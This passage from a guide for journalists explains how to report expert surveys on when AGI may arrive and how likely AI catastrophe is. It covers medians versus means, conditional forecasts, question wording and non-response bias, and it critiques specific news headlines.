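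On the other hand, nobody answered a combined question about tasks and occupations. If the two questions made people think of different things, 2073 is not a forecast for either. It also isn't in the journal paper, so a reader who looks up the survey will find 2047 and wonder where 2073 came from. For a news story, it seems better to report HLMI and FAOL separately and give more than one point from each distribution.

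For cases where even two percentages are too much, Adamczewski's shortest wording suggests writing that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, a period with 60% of the probability. Another weakness of this wording is that it leaves out the one-in-five chance of an earlier date, which may well matter most to a reader choosing a career or a government planning for unemployment.

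### When the forecast depends on an "if"

News reports of the median year from the spring 2026 round of LEAP, Wave 8, can easily omit a condition as well as the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11. One question produced an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A second question assumed that this happens and produced a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

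Those three dates leave out the futures in which the panel doesn't recognize AGI this century. To include them, one can multiply each chance by 0.8:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62% | about 49% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts 62.5% in the middle of 2057.

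This calculation is an illustration, not a survey result, so a reporter shouldn't print 2057 as the panel's date. It assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. If the rise is slowing by then, as it probably is, the probability reaches 50% about a year earlier. The calculation also multiplies the medians of two separate questions, which is a bigger problem. Panelists who doubt that AGI will come this century may also be the ones who would expect it late, and the effect on the combined forecast can't be worked out without the individual answers.

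But the rough numbers are good enough to rule out "experts expect AGI by 2050". The overall chance of AGI by 2050 comes out at about 40%, so the panel seems to have thought it slightly less likely than not. That makes the headline a worse error than presenting an even chance as an expectation.

The institute's own article encourages the mistake. Its heading for this result says that most experts expect AGI before 2100, which the 80% figure supports, but then gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the "if". The next heading says that experts predict AI will complete eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2030, but in the text below it the median expert gives this a 50% chance. Reporters often work from headings and summaries, so even a careful research group's headings need checking against the text.

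A story also needs the phrase "most panelists will agree", because people were predicting the panel's later opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier LEAP report after a misunderstanding about a question of this kind.

### Whether a range costs readers' trust

Editors may fear that a range will make the experts or the newspaper look uninformed. The best-known test of this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531.

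In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, for example 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop with the range could have been chance, but the drop with the sentence was clear. Trust in the report's writers was practically the same with the range as without it (4.58 and 4.55). It was lower with the sentence (4.19), but this drop did not recur in the second experiment.

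These were facts about the present, and the unemployment range went only about 5% either side of the estimate. A forecast that runs from 2031 to 2110 is about the future and has a much wider range. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues tried doubling and halving the range, which had little effect on trust, but even the doubled range was narrow compared with those in AGI surveys.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They also gave some participants a range of 10% to 34%. This may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not reduce trust in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, they tested ranges for current deaths and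 predicted future deaths, and found that the ranges had minimal effect in either case. Mentioning uncertainty without giving numbers, however, could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

In other studies, stating the uncertainty sometimes lowered trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials of a text on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In Norway, readers found one version of the text less trustworthy when it included a margin of error, while in the United States the drop was much smaller and not statistically significant. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of such research, suggests that people may respond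 better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

Disagreement among experts may reduce their credibility more than a range does. In one experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, participants read about a medicine and rated the credibility of the sources. The average rating was about 49 when the information was ambiguous and 38 when it was conflicting. When the sources were doctors, the ratings were 62 and 51. A story that reports two camps of AI researchers might therefore make both camps less believable. But where the camps exist, as they do for FAOL, leaving them out would gain the experts trust by misleading readers.

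None of these experiments used an AGI date, so it is unknown how readers would react to a range of nearly 80 years. The evidence still favors numbers over a general warning. Many stories caution readers with a sentence like "experts stress that the timing is highly uncertain". That sentence resembles the one that did worst in the experiments, and readers can't tell from it whether the uncertainty is five years or a century.

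### Wordings that keep the range

The headline proposed earlier, with its "50% chance by 2047", is accurate. If the range is the news, two points fit in almost the same space:

> AI that beats humans at every task: 20% chance by 2031, 80% by 2110

The journal paper's own low point, a 10% chance by 2027, is less suitable for a headline at the end of 2026. Readers would take it as a forecast for the coming year, but it comes from researchers' answers in October 2023.

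An editor who can't fit any percentage can leave out the year as well:

> AI researchers split on when machines could do every task

The first paragraph then has to supply the numbers, with the respondents' doubt and their disagreement in separate sentences:

> AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey collectively gave a 20% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2031, a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. They disagreed widely. Among those who were asked when the chance would reach 50%, about one in seven chose a date within 7 years and about as many chose one at least 50 years away.

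The verb "expect" is best kept for probabilities well above one half. The LEAP result has such a probability, and it belongs to the year 2100:

> Expert panel puts chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%

The year 2050 can follow in the text, along with its condition:

> The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

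For the result that TIME reported as unanimous, the share itself is short enough:

> Seven in ten AI researchers in survey want higher priority for safety research

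## Reporting extinction percentages without changing their meaning

Surveys that ask researchers when AGI will arrive often also ask how badly it could turn out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic in September 2026 around a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Millions of people had just learned that AI researchers trade estimates of "p(doom)", a person's own probability that AI will end in catastrophe, and that some are 10%, 20% or far higher. Someone quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) called such numbers a "gut feeling".

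A p(doom) is one person's opinion, and ESPAI collected more than 2,600 comparable answers in 2023. A reporter can accurately write that the median respondent gave a 5% chance, that the mean answer was about 16%, or that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Shortening the median to "there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction" turns it into a claim about the actual risk, which no survey of opinions can support.

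### Ten answers and three summaries

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction:

> 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 60%

The two answers in the middle are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 153, so the mean is 15.3%. Four of the ten people, or 40%, gave 10% or more. The real answers to the broadest extinction question look similar, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16%, and 47% of people giving 10% or more.

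The three summaries also change by different amounts when somebody changes their answer. If the most worried person goes from 60% to 100%, the mean rises to 19.3%, while the median and the share stay the same. If the two people at 5% both move to 10%, the median doubles and the share rises to 60%, but the mean rises only to 16.3%. A story that compares the median from one survey with the mean from another can therefore report a change in opinion that never happened. Joining a median and a mean into a range, such as "5% to 16%", is also misleading, because it doesn't show how far the answers spread, which in the invented example is from 0% to 60%.

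The three numbers summarize ten people's answers, and none of them is the actual chance of extinction. The ten people can't all be right, and their answers don't show who is. If six of them were replaced by less worried colleagues, the median would fall but the danger would not change.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* makes this mistake in its headline. Its opening sentence attributes the 5% to the survey as a fact, even though the next paragraph quotes the survey team's warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". The headline also implies that the researchers share one view, but only two of the ten invented researchers would have said 5%.

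Felton (2024), on the science site IFLScience, has a better headline, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, because it describes what many researchers think. But the line below it says that "overall" they put the odds at around five percent. Most people would take "overall" to mean an average, and the average was higher. The headline of BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* says the survey "sets the chances" of extinction, though the text copies the correct shares from the abstract. An editor could have used those shares in the headline.

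Decrypt, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, made a different mistake by presenting a probability as a share of people. It reported that only around 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. The error makes worry look much rarer than it was. About one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance of an outcome on the scale of human extinction, and more than a third gave at least 10%.

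The reverse confusion is just as easy because the most useful results contain two percentages, a share of respondents and a probability. Gizmodo wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" possibility of extinction. The optimists are the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who gave it more than zero must be at least 48% and is probably much higher. Among the ten invented researchers, six gave at least 5% and eight gave more than zero.

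The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" matters because many people answer with round numbers, so a lot of respondents may have given exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues write in one passage that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but they write "at least a 10% chance" in their abstract. The abstract must be right, at least for the question with the 51% figure. The median answer to that question was 10%, and if 51% of respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

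A headline can keep the people and the probability apart:

> Most AI researchers in survey see at least a 5% risk of AI catastrophe

### The wording of the questions

"Catastrophe" is vague, and the first paragraph has to say what it covers. That depends on which question the number comes from.

Nearly all respondents answered a general question about HLMI. They assumed that it will exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run", from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later in the survey each person also got one of three narrower questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in answer to criticism of the survey, has the three side by side. All of them ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what causes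 this and by when:

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

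Gizmodo reported in its opening sentence a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity. The question about control is the only one of the four with a median of 10%, so Gizmodo attached the 5% figure to the wrong question.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. If AI systems permanently ran the world and left everyone alive but without any say, that could count as severe and permanent disempowerment. "Extremely bad" may be broader still, since extinction is only the example in brackets, and a respondent may have been thinking of a lasting dictatorship.

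The survey can't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, which Grace considers one of its limitations. She suspects that share may be small. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers tend to worry more about those. The team chose the broader wording because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, and for many purposes the distinction doesn't matter. But in AI Impacts' answer, Grace warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead, perhaps more than one would expect, because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind.

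Her own paper doesn't always follow this advice. It puts the three narrower questions under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", though its abstract uses the more careful phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction". A reporter who wants a short phrase could use "human extinction or a similar catastrophe".

There is a little evidence on how answers change when a question leaves out disempowerment. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Ezra Karger and others asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both are lower than ESPAI's 5%, but the study also had a deadline and a much smaller panel (59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks), so the difference can't be attributed to the omission of disempowerment.

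The ESPAI answers aren't consistent with one another either. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so answers to the second question in the table should be at least as high as answers to the third, but they were lower. The same thing happened in 2022, and Grace (2022) suggested that this might just be because different people got the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The shares fit this explanation. On the second question, 47% of people answered 10% or more, which puts the median just below the divide, and on the third 51% did, which puts it just above. A difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The phrase about control may also have made a particular disaster easier to imagine.

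Random assignment of respondents can't explain the gap between the first question and the others, because almost everybody answered both kinds. They gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, but their mean was between 14% and 19% when they gave a single probability for extinction or disempowerment. Most people would presumably call either of those extremely bad, so the first figure should be higher, especially as it assumes that HLMI exists. Perhaps respondents gave lower answers to the first question because they had to leave room for four other outcomes. The mean almost doubled between two questions in one sitting, which is a good reason not to report it with decimal points.

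Some critics suspect that people who write 5% have no feel for small probabilities and really mean something like one in a million. Karger and his colleagues found an extreme case among college graduates. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than those who answered in percent.

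Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone with a tiny number in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, but many respondents answered well above 5%, which is hard to explain as rounding up from one in a million. People who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than the rest. This answers the point about rounding fairly convincingly, but it doesn't rule out that AI researchers would also give lower numbers after reading about lightning. As far as Grace knows, nobody has repeated the experiment.

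With the wording restored, the paragraph under the headline could read:

The median respondent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 5% chance that advances in AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered, and 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Researchers who got differently worded questions gave somewhat different answers.

### Why the percentage has no date

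The abstract of the 2023 paper mentions the year 2047. A few sentences later, it gives the share of researchers who put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. News stories tend to keep that order. BroBible quotes the sentence with 2047, tells readers that "it gets even more scary", and moves on to the extinction figures. A reader could easily conclude that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of extinction in 2047.

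The survey doesn't give a probability of extinction by the time high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. The general question is about the long run, and two of the narrower ones have no time limit. Only one has a limit, the next 100 years, which means by 2123 for people who answered in October 2023. A respondent could expect HLMI in 2040 and expect any catastrophe to come in 2110.

Multiplying a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome gives 2.5%, but this isn't the chance of catastrophe by 2047. The 50% is the chance that somebody could build HLMI by then, whether or not anyone does. The 5% covers everything that happens after HLMI, however long it takes. The two probabilities also may not be independent, since people who expect HLMI early may think it more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare.

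The 5% from the general question is also conditional, because it assumes that HLMI will exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 10% chance that the result is extremely bad. That researcher should answer 10%, although their overall chance of a disaster from HLMI is 6%. The narrower questions don't mention HLMI, so respondents had to include disasters from AI that falls short of it and allow for the possibility that advanced AI never comes.

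So the two results belong in separate sentences, ideally in separate paragraphs, and the second needs a short warning:

The survey did not ask researchers when such a catastrophe might happen. One version of the question covered the next 100 years, and the others had no time limit.

### The claim about half of AI researchers

The best-known extinction statistic comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI. Of the 559 people who answered the general question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Only 162 people answered the question about human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them gave 10% or more.

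In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of a nonprofit that criticizes the technology industry, made the result famous in a talk. According to the transcript of Center for Humane Technology's *The Ai Dilemma*, 50% of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans "go extinct from our inability to control AI". The phrase about control identifies the survey question, and "50%" is about right for it. But the talk attributes the answers of 162 respondents to AI researchers in general, and it leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered.

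According to a transcript at The Singju Post, the talk then compared humanity to passengers about to board a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that everybody goes down. This comparison at least keeps the share of engineers separate from the probability they give. But the engineers would be judging a particular plane on today's flight, and they would know how often such planes crash. The survey question covered any future AI and gave no date, and there are no earlier cases to count.

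NBC's version was more accurate than the talk. In an interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Video Link*, the presenter Lester Holt said that "nearly half" of the AI researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI could "eventually" lead to an extremely bad outcome like human extinction. That matches the 48% on the general question. Holt described the respondents and the outcome correctly, and "eventually" doesn't imply a deadline, but he left out the condition that HLMI exists.

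Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, used the claim in a TIME essay comparing the world's reaction to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*. He wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a ten percent chance "of causing human extinction", and Futurism repeated the sentence word for word. His wording omits the phrase about control, which makes the claim simpler and less accurate. AI Impacts also asked about AI advances in general. The median answer to that question was 5%, so fewer than half of the 149 respondents can have given 10% or more.

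Critics of the claim objected to how few people it was based on. The 162 people who answered the question were about 4% of the 4,271 researchers AI Impacts had contacted, which made the statistic seem to rest on a 4% response rate. The actual response rate in 2022, meaning the share of invited people who took the survey, was 17%. The 4% figure is lower because it counts people who never saw the question as if they had refused to answer it.

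Grace replies in the AI Impacts article that the team assigned the questions at random, and a random sample of a group gives an unbiased, though less precise, picture of the whole group. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the general question and 95% answered one of the three narrower ones. Grace also calculated that if the few people who dropped out or skipped the question that year had been the least worried of all, the medians for both kinds of question would still have been 5%.

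This settles the question of the 4%, but the figures of 97% and 95% are for 2023, and the famous claim comes from the 2022 survey. Of that survey's 738 respondents, 559 answered the general question, and 311 answered one of the two narrower questions asked that year. Over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, so few people can have refused. But 27% of respondents didn't finish the survey, compared with 5% a year later, and those who dropped out might not have answered like the others.

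A sample of 162 is also small. Even if it were random, a result near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The 2023 round had a larger sample, with 661 people answering the same question about control, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%.

So half of respondents, on one version of the question, is a result that has held up. It has not held up on the general question, where the share fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. (The median was 5% both times, which is a good example of what a median can hide.) A writer who still uses Holt's wording with "nearly half" is using a number that the next survey replaced. The claim that can still be printed is longer than Tegmark's:

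> In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who were asked gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI will lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

The people who take such a survey may also differ from those who ignore it, and getting more answers to one question doesn't correct for that.

### The 3% whose main worry is existential risk

Since 2025 reporters have also been able to cite a much smaller percentage. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London (UCL) survey with 4,260 usable responses from the summer of 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or does it irreversible harm.

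This result is compatible with ESPAI, in which the median researcher sees a 5% chance of something like extinction. The 5% is a probability, while the 3% is the share of people who named existential risk when the UCL question allowed only one worry. All ten invented researchers could answer "misinformation", including the one who gives extinction a 60% chance but considers it too far off to worry about. The median would still be 5%, though none of them would have named existential risk.

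In ESPAI, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. More than half of those who answered a related question attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

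In the UCL survey, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks. Similarly, 68% of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still saw a 5% chance of disaster.

How UCL sorted the answers affects the 3% too. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up categories, which the team revised. Then the team sorted all 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. These are some of the results:

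| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No worry in the table comes close to a majority, so 3.4% doesn't show that researchers don't care about existential risk, any more than 7.1% shows that they don't care about jobs. "Alignment and control" is the worry that AI won't do what people want or won't let them stop it, which is one of the main routes to the catastrophes in ESPAI's questions. "Disempowerment" is part of the wording of those questions. The four AI-risk rows add up to 10.4%, though some answers are probably in more than one row, and not everybody who worries about control is thinking of the end of humanity. If the categories had been drawn differently, the headline number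 could have been two or three times as high, though still a small minority.

Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data, which suggest only that few researchers consider the existential threat their biggest concern. Later in the article, Karanam adds that the 3% doesn't tell the full story and that a larger group worried about the control of advanced AI, but a reporter in a hurry will copy the headline.

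O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to ESPAI. They argue that asking experts to put a probability on extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and reveals very little about how uncertain or divided they are. This is a fair criticism of stories that print a single 5%, but less fair to the survey, since answers to the extinction questions vary enormously and the paper says so repeatedly. They also write that ESPAI leaves no room for other ways of looking at risk, although it asked about eleven developments and let respondents add their own.

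The open question in the UCL survey had the advantage of not mentioning extinction, so respondents who named it thought of it themselves, whereas ESPAI mentioned it to everyone. The UCL survey is better for a story about what AI researchers worry about day to day, but it doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. A third kind of question asks whether a catastrophe is plausible. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That figure is also a share of people, and they may consider such a catastrophe plausible but far from likely.

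If a story uses both surveys, two sentences can stop them from looking like a contradiction:

> Only 3% of AI researchers in a 2024 survey named existential risk when asked for their single biggest worry. In a separate survey a year earlier, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5%.

### When a late date becomes "no threat"

Reporters and researchers have also made the opposite mistake of treating answers about timing as answers about danger. The clearest case is from 2016. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom had alarmed the public with surveys of the wrong people. That March, the AAAI sent a poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honored for long and significant contributions to the field.

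The poll had one question. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, it quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows answered:

| Superintelligence expected | Share of Fellows |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
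| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He argued that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon. The last two rows add up to 92.5%, and BioEdge, a bioethics site, reported that 92% of the experts thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. No Fellow had said that, since the phrase was Etzioni's and not one of the four answers.

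Stuart Russell was among the 80. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied in the same magazine that Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was nevertheless worried. The poll had not asked anybody about a threat. Bostrom also expected superintelligence to take longer than the median expert did, so by Etzioni's reasoning Bostrom didn't believe in the danger either. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same logic would dismiss climate change, and that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI inevitable. (That would have been wrong too, since people who expect something don't necessarily think it inevitable, but it fits the data no worse than Etzioni's.)

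They then cited a survey about harm, in which Müller and Bostrom questioned the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is much better evidence on whether experts see a threat, but it has limits. The 15% covers two outcomes, one of which is merely bad, so nobody should quote it as a chance of extinction. Only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017).

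Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, thought little could be concluded from Etzioni's poll, even about timing. The question didn't say how sure a person had to be before naming a period. If the Fellows gave dates by which they were 90% sure, their answers look similar to those in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The four options were also very coarse, since "more than 25 years" covers both someone who expects superintelligence in 2042 and someone who expects it in 2500.

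Etzioni replied in November 2016, apologized for having quoted an insult to Bostrom, and said that all sides agreed on using data to assess claims about AI risk. Etzioni had never ruled out the danger, and in an interview with Inverse called it reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. That view about urgency is defensible and has some support from the poll, but the headline presented it as a view about whether there is any threat.

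A headline that stays with the poll's question would have been less exciting:

> Most AI experts in poll expect superintelligence, but not within 25 years

The next sentence could then have told readers that the poll did not ask whether it would be dangerous.

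## Saying who answered and when they were asked

Etzioni's experts were 80 Fellows of a scientific society. The 2047 figure comes from a much larger and more ordinary group. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. After 1,607 messages bounced, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

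One co-authored paper was enough to get an invitation. Respondents had typically worked in their area of AI for five years, so it is fair to call them "AI researchers" but an exaggeration to call them "leading experts". PYMNTS called them "the people building artificial intelligence systems", which suggests engineers at OpenAI or Google. Some respondents did work in industry, but people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who didn't respond. "Researchers who had recently published at major AI conferences" is nearly exact, though one of the six venues is a journal.

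### Why half of respondents may not be half of AI researchers

In the 2023 survey, 51% of those who got the question about losing control of AI gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Writers often report this as "half of AI researchers", but only 15% of the people invited answered the survey. If about half of them hold that view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if none of the other 85% agree, to about 92.5%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is at all likely, but a writer needs some reason to think that the researchers who didn't respond hold roughly the same views as those who did.

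If the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't, the survey has non-response bias. A bigger sample doesn't remove this bias. If worried people are twice as likely as others to reply, they will be equally overrepresented in a sample of 200 and a sample of 20,000.

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey, and pointed out that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how large this bias could be. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome. For the true share to be 20%, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to answer as others, which he found implausible for a survey about "progress in AI". Response rates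 differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5 times. With a bias of that size, he wrote, the true share might be 30% or 50%.

The same arithmetic applies to the 51%. If worried people were 1.5 times as likely to answer, then for every 49 other respondents there would have been only 34 worried ones, instead of 51, had both groups been equally likely to answer. The worried share would then be 34 out of 83, or 41%.

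| Worried researchers' chance of answering, compared with that of others | True share, if 51% of respondents are worried |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as high | 61% |
| The same | 51% |
| 1.5 times as high | 41% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| Three times as high | 26% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Christiano said he didn't have much to go on, and his range is a judgment based on experience with other surveys and topics. The range seems reasonable, and it means the survey is good evidence that at least a large minority of AI researchers take such outcomes seriously, but not good enough evidence for a news story to say "half of AI researchers" without adding "who answered".

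### The evidence on non-response

Grace's defense of the survey, in the AI Impacts FAQ, rests on several separate observations, and they don't all protect the same numbers.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, so people who were especially worried about them, or especially tired of the subject, had little to react to. Some may still have guessed that the survey covered risks, because the email included some authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, and the survey had been in the news. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

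Payment gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their opinions. The team first tested it on two random groups of 1,003 addresses, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. Fifty dollars presumably means more to a graduate student than to an engineer at a large company, which may be one reason industry researchers responded at a lower rate. When lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100, Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate.

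Only about 5% of respondents dropped out partway, so the extinction questions can't have driven many away. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people at 5% or more would only fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would be just under 5%. The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey could change these results much more.

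Grace and colleagues could compare non-respondents with respondents only by their characteristics. They took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up their gender, region, citations, employer and the year they started a doctorate. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Women gave less extreme forecasts of both good and bad outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the forecast date for HLMI.

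Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the 50% year earlier, but by less than a year, according to a rough calculation from the group sizes in the paper.

The strongest evidence for the extinction figures comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey because they feel strongly about it, so campaigners are probably not the source of the 5%.

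Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. (Reporters should avoid an appendix table in which 71% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Since only 38% of all respondents gave even 10%, that would leave almost nobody in the middle group above 10%, so the table probably contains a mistake.)

These checks leave some room for bias. Researchers with the same employer, region and citation count can still disagree about AI, and one who disagrees with the survey's premise may delete the email. Among people who have thought little about the subject, those who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests that paying some people much more than $50 would help to measure it.

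The dates are more vulnerable to self-selection than the risk figures. People invited to a survey about "the future of AI progress" could more or less tell that it would ask about timing, but not that it would ask about extinction. Those who find AI progress exciting may have been more likely to click, and they may expect faster progress. AI Impacts reports the median extinction estimate among people who had thought little about the subject, but doesn't report the equivalent median for HLMI. But only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so there can't have been very many enthusiasts for that particular question.

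All this is too much for a news story, but the response rate fits into a clause:

> Of about 18,500 researchers who received the survey, 15% answered. Their views may differ from those of the researchers who did not.

### Comparing response rates between surveys

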